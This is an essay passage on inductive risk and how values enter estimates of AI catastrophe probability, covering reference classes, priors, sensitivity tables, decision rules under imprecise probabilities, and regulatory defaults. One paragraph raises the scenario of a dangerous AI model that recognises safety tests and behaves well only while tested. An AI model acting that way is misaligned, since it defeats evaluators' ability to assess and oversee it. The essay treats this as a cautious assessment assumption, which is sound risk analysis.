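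Rudner also mentioned the first atomic bomb. He asked what probability the physicists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, why they thought it was high enough, and whether anyone had consciously put the question that way.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name inductive risk to the chance of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. A short calculation shows how the harm from each error affects the evidence a person should demand. Suppose a government must decide whether to act on a warning, and the danger is real with probability *p*. Acting on a false alarm costs *C*₁, failing to act on a real danger costs *C*₂, and a correct decision costs nothing. Then

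expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *C*₁

expected cost of not acting = *p* × *C*₂

Acting is better when *p* × *C*₂ is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

| How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm | Probability above which to act |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

The simpler rule *p* > *C*/*L*, for a precaution that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, is a special case. A government that takes the precaution pays *C* whether or not the danger is real, so a false alarm costs *C* and a missed danger costs *L* − *C*. With these values, the two formulas give the same threshold.

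The formula also shows when a disagreement about p(doom) matters. Leaving aside their different deadlines, Hubinger's 10% justifies a precaution if a missed danger is more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and the superforecasters' 0.38% justifies it if the ratio is more than 262. Either estimate justifies the precaution for someone who puts the ratio at 1,000, but only Hubinger's does for someone who puts it at 50.

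They may also disagree about how much harm a false alarm would do. Swoboda and colleagues discuss critics who think that warnings of extinction distract the public from misinformation and biased systems while drawing investment to AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the worry. So *C*₁ is partly empirical too, and better evidence could change it.

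### Choices inside a study

Rudner was writing about the moment a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists run the same risk earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant that many countries limit.

In a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave dioxin to female rats for two years, with 50 rats at each dose, and examined their livers for tumours. Some growths were hard to classify, and experts who re-examined the liver slides in 1980 and 1990 got different counts each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading, at the paper industry's request, settled disagreements by vote and counted four out of seven as a consensus. Calling every doubtful growth harmless could make dioxin look safer than it is and leave the public with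 too little protection, while calling them all cancerous could burden industry with needless rules.

Interpreting the results raised a reference class problem. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, which could mean that small amounts of dioxin are harmless. Toxicologists generally assume that a poison does nothing below some threshold dose. Radiation, however, carries some risk at any dose, because a single particle can start a cancer. Dioxin doesn't fit neatly into either class because, unlike radiation, it seems not to damage DNA, but it helps cells that are already damaged grow into tumours.

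The rat studies couldn't settle whether dioxin has a threshold, a dose below which it doesn't cause cancer. If the lowest dose gave each rat an extra 1% chance of cancer, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no extra cancers among 50 rats. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States. Douglas concluded that scientists choosing between such assumptions should consider which error would do more harm.

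Estimates of AI risk involve similar choices. Like the doubtful slides, nuclear weapons can be counted in two ways: as a safe invention or as one whose outcome is still unknown. Choosing whether to compare AI with past inventions or with displaced species is like choosing between ordinary poisons and radiation. In both cases the record is too short to show which comparison is right, and the choice can change the answer a hundredfold.

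Douglas distinguishes between direct and indirect roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is the reason for a choice, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent. Douglas accepts direct roles in deciding what to study and which methods are ethical, but never in deciding what is true. In an indirect role, a value only helps decide how much uncertainty is tolerable, so it matters less as the evidence improves. A forecaster who compares AI to an invading species in order to make governments act gives a value a direct role. The role is indirect if the forecaster finds both that comparison and a less alarming one plausible, and picks the more alarming one because missing a catastrophe would be worse than raising a false alarm.

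Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objects that the distinction is ambiguous. It could concern either the role a value plays in an argument or whether the scientist intends the consequences. It is hard to apply here because both forecasters would publish the same number and might not be sure of their own motives. Douglas's safeguard is also weak for AI. Values in an indirect role have little influence when the evidence nearly settles a question, but reasonable weights on the same base rates gave estimates from 0.03% to 25%. Even if values were used only to choose within that range, they would still determine most of the answer.

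### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept any hypothesis, and let other people decide what to do with those probabilities.

Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose tests leave a 0.5% chance of live virus, and that the doctor would tolerate 0.01% and the vet 2%. Declaring the vaccine safe would endanger the children, while declaring it unsafe would needlessly deprive the monkeys of it. If a scientist instead reports the 0.5% chance, the doctor can reject the vaccine and the vet can use it.

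A p(doom) has even more users than the vaccine result. A legislator, an insurer and a student choosing a career may all rely on the same number, and each has different things to lose. If a forecaster adjusts the number to suit one of them, it will mislead the others. On Jeffrey's view, values belong in *C*₁ and *C*₂, where each user can supply their own, and not in *p*.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has still accepted the hypothesis that 0.5% is the right probability, and has had to judge whether the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state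 the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability.

Jeffrey has the stronger argument about belief. A skater can be 80% confident that the ice will hold without first accepting a theory about that 80%. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, similarly argues that inductive risk doesn't force an idealised Bayesian scientist to make value judgments. But real forecasters have to work out their numbers, and at some point they stop checking. Freitas-Groff could have counted inventions from more lists. How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm a wrong number would do.

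Publishing a number also has consequences. Douglas holds scientists responsible, like anyone else, for the foreseeable results of their errors, because the public treats what they say as authoritative. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, wonders whether a scientist who has described the uncertainty as well as possible must also consider what happens if that description is wrong. If not, Jeffrey's division of labour still holds, at least for scientists who can describe their uncertainty well.

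According to *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, Jeffrey's ideal can be achieved when the choice of method adds little uncertainty about the probabilities and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition. Switching from one kind of average to another changed Freitas-Groff's estimate by a factor of more than a hundred, and journalists have misreported the outcomes and deadlines that published figures refer to.

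### The form of the answer

*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Steele 2012) defends Rudner's conclusion on the grounds that scientists have to communicate their results in the form policymakers need, which may not fit what the scientists believe.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses set phrases for ranges of probability. "Very unlikely" means 0 to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0 to 1%. An AI researcher who had to use this scale might have only a vague belief that the probability of catastrophe is somewhere between 0.5% and 3%. "Exceptionally unlikely" might reassure people too much, and "very unlikely" might frighten them needlessly. The researcher's belief already takes the evidence into account, so the choice of phrase can't be based on the evidence alone. A survey that accepts only a single number creates the same difficulty.

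Speakers at the AAP (2026) conference, a meeting of Australasian philosophers, argued that even perfect reporting of probabilities wouldn't separate facts from values, because scientists also help decide which policies and outcomes are worth considering. A forecaster who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 leaves out permanent disempowerment, and one who estimates the risk from building advanced AI, but not the risk from doing without it, leaves out half of Cowen's comparison. These omissions are reasons to ask for several probabilities, but they don't show that any one of those probabilities depends on values.

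### Priorities built into the models

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg raised a more fundamental challenge, arguing that values can influence the probability estimate itself. In Parker's account of their argument, climate scientists estimate the probability of a given amount of warming by running many computer models and seeing how the results spread. Those results depend on decades of decisions about which physical processes to include and how to simplify them. Evidence often didn't settle those decisions, and social priorities influenced them. Modellers worked harder on surface temperature and drought than on air pressure high in the atmosphere, because people live on the surface. Nobody can now trace how each decision affected the results, so nobody can correct for those effects.

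Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, put the point in Bayesian terms. Scientists would like to know

P(hypothesis | new evidence and everything they already know)

but nobody can calculate with everything they already know. They use a model in its place, and the model simplifies most where its builders cared least about accuracy. If the builders had cared about different things, the calculated probability would have been different even though scientists knew exactly the same facts. This isn't wishful thinking, because nobody needs to have wanted a particular answer.

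A reference class also stands in for background knowledge that is too large to use directly. Freitas-Groff took inventions from a Wikipedia timeline, which lists what its editors considered historic. The extinction figures cover large animals and mammals, which scientists have studied far more closely than insects. People with other interests would have left different records, which might have produced higher or lower base rates.

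Things other than priorities can also settle an open choice. Parker points out that modellers may add a process simply because they already have the computer code or know that process best. Majszak (2025) adds tacit knowledge and intuition, which are subjective but not moral. A forecaster may likewise use a list because it was the easiest to find.

Parker also expects values to influence coarse estimates less than precise ones. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 10%, which covers Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means for all five classes (0.005% to 6.7%). A forecaster who used that phrase wouldn't have to choose among the classes. But the phrase is too coarse for the decisions at stake. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1%, and "very unlikely" doesn't show whether the probability is above or below it.

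Choosing a prior involves the same freedom. Parker and Winsberg describe a 2015 argument by Steel that scientists often have no precise degrees of belief to start from. In Steel's account, scientists choose a mathematical distribution to represent what they think, perhaps partly according to which errors it could lead to. In the count of 81 inventions, the choice of prior changed the estimate fiftyfold.

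The influence of past priorities is easier to undo for base rates than for climate models. Anyone who distrusts the list of inventions can substitute another and quickly redo the calculation. No one can do the same with an expert's overall impression. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, imagines asking an expert whether there is time to cross the road before a truck arrives. A yes or no combines a belief about the truck with a judgment of how bad it would be to get hit, and even the expert may struggle to separate the two. A researcher who feels that the risk of catastrophe is above 10% may also be unsure how much of that feeling is belief and how much is alarm.

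### Counting the stakes twice

There is a strong argument that people shouldn't let the stakes influence their probability estimates. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $50. If the probability of the loss is 1%, the precaution saves $0.50 on average and isn't worth taking. Now suppose an adviser who is worried about the loss raises the estimate to 5% to be safe. The expected saving becomes $2.50, and the precaution seems worth taking. But the $50 already accounts for the size of the loss, so the adviser has counted it twice.

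Raising the probability fivefold has the same effect on the calculation as raising the loss from 50 to 250. If 50 is too low, the adviser can correct it, and any loss above 100 would justify the precaution at a probability of 1%. Other people could then see the change and dispute it.

Hidden adjustments also accumulate. Suppose a researcher, an adviser and a minister each multiply the odds by five as a safety margin, without knowing about the others. A probability of 1% becomes 56%, even though each adjustment seemed modest. A higher estimate is also not always more cautious, because the same inflated number that supports testing models before release could also support bombing data centres.

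People can double count in the other direction too. Someone who thinks talk of extinction helps AI companies and harms everyone else may give extinction a lower probability for that reason. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible consequences and more to the conditions that would have to hold for them to occur. That is good advice for estimating *p*, but *C*₂ should still include the worst consequences.

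Jeffrey made a related objection to a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed for cases where nobody can justify a prior. Wald's rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. In the example above, the rule favours taking the precaution, because that means a certain loss of 1, while going without it could mean a loss of 50. Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, following the rule amounts to acting like a Bayesian who holds the least favourable prior. Here, that means acting as if the probability were at least 2%.

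Jeffrey pointed out that this makes little sense as a description of the world. What counts as unfavourable depends on what a person stands to lose, so the world would have to be arranged to hurt whoever was deciding. But he allowed that people are sometimes right to act with the greatest caution. Someone who presumes that AI will be dangerous may be doing this, in which case the presumption doesn't show what they believe.

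If the evidence is equally compatible with 1% and 5%, picking 5% because the loss would be large counts the loss twice, once in choosing the probability and again in multiplying that probability by the loss. A defender of Douglas can reply that double counting requires inflating an honest figure, and that 5% is as honest here as 1%. That is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, but the size of the loss has still influenced the probability. A cautious person can instead keep both figures and take the precaution if either would justify it. This gives the same protection, and people with other priorities can still use the probabilities.

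### Attitudes to epistemic risk

If people shouldn't use moral values to choose a prior and can't choose it from the evidence, they need another basis. One candidate is their attitude to the risk of being wrong, apart from any harm that being wrong would do. The philosopher William James pointed out in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. A person could avoid every error by believing nothing, but would then miss every truth, and believing everything would let in every error. James thought people had to strike their own balance between the two aims.

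Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, applied this idea to probabilities in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022). Suppose a person must choose a prior probability of catastrophe before seeing any evidence. A standard measure of error is the square of the distance from the truth, so a prior of *p* has an error of *p*² if there is no catastrophe and (1 − *p*)² if there is. A prior of 50% has an error of 0.25 either way. A prior of 10% is riskier, because its error is 0.01 if there is no catastrophe but 0.81 if there is.

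On Pettigrew's account, people may differ in how much weight they give to the best case and the worst case. Let *w* be the weight on the best case. For a prior below 50%, the best case is that no catastrophe happens, so the weighted error is

*w* × *p*² + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*)²

If *w* is above one half, the error is lowest at two priors, *p* = 1 − *w* and *p* = *w*. If *w* is one half or less, the best choice is 50%.

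| Weight on the best case | Permitted priors for catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 50% |
| 90% | 10% or 90% |
| 99% | 1% or 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% or 99.9% |

Ana and Ben, who started at 0.1% and 10%, could therefore both be rational without disagreeing about morals or evidence. Ana is simply bolder, which is perhaps surprising because she seems less worried. On this account, neither of them has to consider how bad a catastrophe would be.

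But the attitude that permits Ana's 0.1% equally permits 99.9%. It determines how far from the middle a person may start but not in which direction, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts, which is about direction. The most cautious prior also depends on how someone lists the possibilities, as does the result of applying the principle of indifference. Because these attitudes apply before any evidence comes in, they don't entitle anyone to ignore the record of inventions or of extinctions afterwards.

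Attitudes to error also may not be separate from practical concerns. James was defending religious belief, partly by arguing that someone who waits for proof may lose something very important. If a person is willing to risk being wrong about every subject except the ones that frighten them, their attitude probably depends on the stakes.

### A test of opposite stakes

One way to check whether values influenced a choice is to ask whether someone with the same evidence but opposite stakes would have made it. Suppose Dan thinks missing a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than a false alarm. Ella has an illness that AI might help to cure, and she thinks a needless delay would be worse. They have read the same papers and must choose a reference class for AI.

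Some choices can easily rest on evidence alone. For example, Dan and Ella could both leave out asteroids and the corkscrew. But they might well disagree about how much weight to give displaced species. If Dan gives them most of the weight and Ella gives them little, and each would have made the other's choice in the other's place, then their values caused the difference.

That alone doesn't make either choice wrong. Dan's fear might have led him to study extinctions more carefully than Ella did and to find good evidence. But to defend his choice as an estimate, he has to offer that evidence, because his fear is no reason to think the comparison fits.

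Values can sometimes justify a choice that evidence alone cannot. Dan may want AI companies to prove that their models are safe before releasing them, while Ella may want regulators to prove that the models are dangerous. Each can defend their position by citing the error they consider more harmful, because a burden of proof is a rule about how to act.

A choice can also serve someone's interests without those interests having caused or justified it. An investor in AI gains if the public compares AI with electricity, and a group that raises money to prevent extinction gains if the public compares humans facing AI with gorillas facing humans. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, but either might have chosen the same comparison with nothing to gain.

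The test is hard to run on real people, who can't simply swap stakes. Forecasters could instead choose their reference classes before anyone calculates the base rates. Douglas discusses a similar precaution, in which pathologists don't know which dose a rat received. It couldn't fully work for the dioxin slides, because an expert could recognise the higher doses from the visible liver damage. Forecasters would have the same problem, since most already know that the base rate is high for displaced species and low for past inventions.

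The 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts offers some indirect evidence. Several sceptics considered even a 1% risk far too high to accept, so indifference to extinction can't explain why they compared AI with slow historical change. They and the worried experts seem to have had similar views of how bad a catastrophe would be, yet preferred different comparisons. They may have differed in how much harm they expected from a false alarm, but that would need a separate test.

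The test would also miss the kind of influence that Parker and Winsberg describe. Dan and Ella might both choose past inventions for the same good reasons, but take them from a timeline that reflects what its editors found interesting. To detect that influence, they would have to repeat the estimate with a list someone else compiled for another purpose.

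## Showing the assumptions behind an estimate

Readers can repeat an estimate with a different list only if the forecaster has published the original list and the calculation. Few people who state a p(doom) publish both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating a p(doom), so readers can't tell from the number alone what kind of calculation to repeat. Freitas-Groff, however, shared the spreadsheet and invited readers to copy it and change the weights.

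### A sensitivity table for AI

A sensitivity table shows how an estimate changes when its assumptions change. The effect can be large. In a review of 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of existential hazard, Beard and colleagues describe two teams that estimated the chance that research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both teams multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity would then fail, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

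The table below estimates the chance of human extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI. Every figure is an equally weighted average of two reference classes, displaced species and nine categories of threatening invention. Three choices vary:

- The animal comparison gives 50% if AI is like humans, 6.25% if it is like the average great ape and 0.11% if it is like the average primate.
- The prior for inventions starts at 50% or at 1%, which gives 5% or 0.1% after nine safe categories.
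- The average is either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds.

| AI compared to | Prior for inventions starts at | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 28% | 19% |
| Humans | 1% | 25% | 3.1% |
| Average great ape | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Average great ape | 1% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Average primate | 50% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Average primate | 1% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

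Whether AI is compared to a human or an ordinary ape affects the estimate most, so it is the most useful assumption to discuss if there is time for only one. Depending on the other two choices, this comparison changes the estimate by a factor of 11 to more than 200. The prior changes it by a factor of 1.1 to 24. The averaging rule changes it by at most a factor of 8, and sometimes not at all.

Analysts often start from a central case and change one assumption at a time. If they started here with the average great ape and a 50% prior, they would conclude that the averaging rule doesn't affect the estimate, because it is 5.6% either way. But the estimates match only because the two classes happen to agree in that row. Showing every combination avoids this mistake but soon becomes unmanageable, because ten assumptions with three settings each have 59,049 combinations.

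All twelve results in the table also share some assumptions. Each gives the two classes equal weight, leaves out all other classes, and depends on AI being able to do within fifty years what humans did to other animals over millennia. The table doesn't show which result is most plausible, though readers may be tempted to pick one near the middle.

Another hidden assumption is how hard people will work to prevent a disaster. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people keep reducing risks about as much as they did when the estimate was made. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on risk probabilities doubted that AI has such a baseline. Climate scientists can describe a world without climate policy, but making an AI system do what users want is part of building a product, so nobody can cleanly separate safety work from ordinary development.

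### Ranges and decision rules

Forecasters who can't choose among such results could report a range instead. Freitas-Groff's range for extinction by 2070 is 0.01% to about 17%. Philosophers call this kind of belief an imprecise probability. Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, represents it as a set of probability measures, each a complete and consistent set of credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, some philosophers consider this a natural way to avoid problems with precise probabilities. For example, someone with no reason to prefer 1% to 5% doesn't have to choose between them.

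New evidence updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule. If a test result is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, the range of 0.01% to 17% becomes 0.1% to 67%. The odds at the top of the range are still about 2,000 times those at the bottom.

A range of probabilities can support opposite policies. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 2%. At 0.01%, it would prevent only $5 million in losses on average, and at 1 in 6, it would prevent more than $8 billion. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question posted to an online forum, points out that the usual advice to maximise expected value isn't well defined for a range of probabilities, because each option then has many expected values.

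Decision theorists have proposed several replacements. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compared six of them and showed with a numerical example that they can disagree. Four are applied below to the $1 billion precaution, doing nothing, and a half-measure that costs $600 million and prevents half the loss.

| Rule | Options it permits |
|---|---|
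| Gamma-maximin: choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad | Full precaution |
| Gamma-maximax: choose the option whose best expected result is best | Nothing |
| E-admissibility: choose any option that is best for at least one probability in the range | Full precaution or nothing |
| Maximality: reject an option only if some other option is better for every probability in the range | Any of the three |

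The half-measure is never the best option, because doing nothing is better below 2% and the full precaution is better above it. But neither beats the half-measure across the whole range, so maximality permits it.

Evidence about AI can't show which decision rule to use, because the rules express different attitudes to uncertainty. Reporting a range therefore moves a value judgment out of the probability and into the decision rule. That is an improvement if the government says which rule it uses, because citizens can then object to the rule.

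The cautious rule also gives great power to whoever sets the top of the range. Adding the extinct human species as a reference class would push the top close to 100%, and gamma-maximin would then justify spending almost $50 billion to prevent the $50 billion loss. Risk analysts try to limit this problem by reporting how good the evidence is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) pairs probability ranges with a judgment of the strength of knowledge behind them, which can help a decision-maker choose whether to gather more data before acting. The knowledge behind every reference class for AI catastrophe is weak, so such a rating would be a useful warning but would do little to narrow the range.

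### Betz's defence of value-free science

The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can keep moral and political values out of their results altogether by hedging carefully. He replied to Rudner and Douglas that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns", so that the chance of error no longer matters in practice. Jeffrey had wanted scientists to report probabilities, but Betz also allows them to say only that something is possible, or that it follows from a stated assumption.

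A forecaster can hedge a p(doom) by stating the assumption it depends on. Dan and Ella would probably disagree about whether AI has a 6.25% chance of causing extinction. But they could both accept that the chance is 6.25% if AI affects people as the average great ape species affected large animals, because that figure is little more than arithmetic on the extinction record.

Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, don't think this rescues value-free science. Few claims useful to a government are as certain as "coal burns". To be that sure about global warming, scientists might have to say that the average surface temperature will change by −5°C to 15°C over the next century. For AI, they might have to put the chance of extinction between 0 and 100%. Ward and Creel also cite critics who point out that scientists can be uncertain even about what is possible, and that deciding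 which doubts are reasonable takes a value judgment.

The statement about great apes avoids most of these objections, but only by making its conclusion conditional on the assumption in dispute. Someone also has to choose which conditional statements to publish, and a report that contained only the one about great apes would give a very different impression from a report that contained only the one about humans. Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* surveys the wider debate and concludes that the ideal is very difficult to maintain in its traditional form.

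Ward and Creel still recommend hedging in many cases, for a political reason. They think a claim is suitable for justifying public policy when it rests on standards of evidence that people share, even if it falls short of certainty. Suppose researchers find that a drug helps rodents with a version of Parkinson's disease. Some may distrust inferences from rodents to people, and so disagree that the drug slows Parkinson's, but they can all accept that it slowed the disease in rodents by four to six weeks. A sensitivity table could meet Ward and Creel's test, unlike a p(doom) based on an expert's overall impression, because anyone can check the table's arithmetic and change its inputs.

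### Defaults declared as policy

Agencies that regulate chemicals have to set limits, so they can't just give a range. The US National Research Council considered how they should do this in reports published in 1983 and 1994. In the 1983 report, it defined a default option as the choice that an agency's policy favours when there are no data to the contrary. It urged agencies to distinguish these choices from scientific knowledge, so that policy decisions wouldn't be mistaken for scientific conclusions.

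*Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, a part of the National Academies' 1994 report, examined how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used defaults for substances that cause cancer. One default, like the dioxin studies, concerned whether small doses are harmless. The EPA assumed they aren't, and that a dose a thousand times smaller carries a thousandth of the risk.

The committee explained that this default rested on two scientific conclusions and a policy judgment. The scientific conclusions were that the assumption had substantial support, with no alternative strong enough to replace it for most chemicals, and that it was more cautious than most plausible alternatives. The policy judgment, which a critic could reject while accepting both conclusions, was that the agency should use a cautious model when it doesn't know which is right.

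A default puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a different assumption, and sometimes they can meet it. Under another of its defaults, the EPA treated a substance that causes cancer in animals as a cancer risk to people. Several chemicals, as well as unleaded petrol, gave male rats kidney tumours, but the tumours seemed to depend on a protein that male rats produce and that researchers couldn't detect in humans. In 1991 the EPA listed the criteria a chemical had to meet, had outside scientists review them, and concluded that tumours caused solely in this way shouldn't count as evidence of human risk. Some researchers still thought that a different mechanism, which might also operate in people, explained the data at least as well.

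The EPA had never said clearly how much evidence it needed before departing from a default, and the National Academies committee couldn't agree on a standard either. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argued that the agency should give equal weight to scientific plausibility and caution when judging its assumptions. In another appendix to the committee's report, Roger McClellan and Warner North doubted that this was a useful standard for deciding when to depart from a default. They wanted risk assessments to reflect current scientific understanding. The committee did agree that having no defaults would also be a policy decision. Without them, assessors might choose a model for each chemical according to whether regulating it was politically feasible.

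*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) is sceptical of attempts to keep science and policy apart in this way. It argues that scientists and officials have pretended that only officials need to consider consequences. It adds that a company or campaign with enough money can almost always find a qualified expert to make a reasonable case for another method. If so, an agency needs strict conditions for departing from its defaults, but people will probably still argue about whether someone has met them, however they are worded.

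An equivalent for AI could start with whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of safety. By default, assessors might assume that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and behave well. The scientific basis for this default would be that clean results are compatible with it and that it gives a higher estimate of risk than the alternative. The policy basis would be a preference for caution. To overturn the default, a developer might have to show independent reviewers that the model couldn't distinguish the tests from real use. Carla, the engineer who gave her company's model a 2% chance of being dangerous, would keep her estimate near 2% under this default and lower it to about 0.1% if the developer overturned it.

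A full set of defaults would also specify the outcome, the period, and the reference class that supplies the starting probability. The 1994 committee wanted decision-makers to hear about well-supported alternatives even when the agency kept its default. AI assessors could likewise report the estimate under the main rival assumption.

Some rules for AI already contain defaults. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025, but they can argue that a particular model doesn't pose a systemic risk. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Both defaults concern what a model can do and don't supply a reference class or a starting probability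 for catastrophe.

### Keeping the numbers out of public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction, for reasons of political legitimacy as well as accuracy. Someone who predicts the odds in a horse race doesn't have to give reasons, because people can ignore the prediction. But people can't ignore a law, so a government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to them, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation.

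They consider this especially important when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. For instance, a government might stop developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who would have benefited could fairly ask why they should make that sacrifice, and they couldn't check an answer like "an expert feels that the risk is 10%".

Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials may not understand the numbers as forecasters do. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a p(doom) about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

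They don't object to forecasters publishing estimates, and they want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development. A reader replied that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

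If the probability of a loss is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, a precaution that fully prevents it is worthwhile across the whole range only if it costs less than a ten-thousandth of the loss, and is never worthwhile if it costs more than a sixth. A government still has to accept or refuse precautions whose costs fall between those limits. When it refuses a $1 billion precaution that would fully prevent a $50 billion loss, it acts as if the probability were below 2%, even if no official states a probability.

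Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the government may refuse on principle, whatever it thinks the probability is. In a footnote, they call the burden of evidence asymmetric because people use high estimates to justify limiting freedom. Anyone who does so must defend the estimate, including against the charge that it is inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

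This answer assumes that a government needs more justification for restricting AI than for permitting it. But permitting a company to build a dangerous system would expose everyone else to a risk they hadn't agreed to. If reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is dangerous, they can also reject the belief that it is safe. Leaving out the probabilities doesn't settle the disagreement between the many liberals who think state coercion needs special justification and people who would treat AI developers like drug companies, which must show that a product is safe before they sell it.

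The footnote states a default and the reason for it, as the 1994 committee wanted the EPA to do, but it doesn't specify how good a forecast would have to be to justify a restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence clearly, and leave policymakers to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that scientific advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages that serve different goals. Sarma and colleagues give a reason to want more than one package for AI. A government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. One package might put the burden of proof on regulators and another on developers. If both packages used the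 same sensitivity table, a legislator could reject either one without disputing its probabilities.
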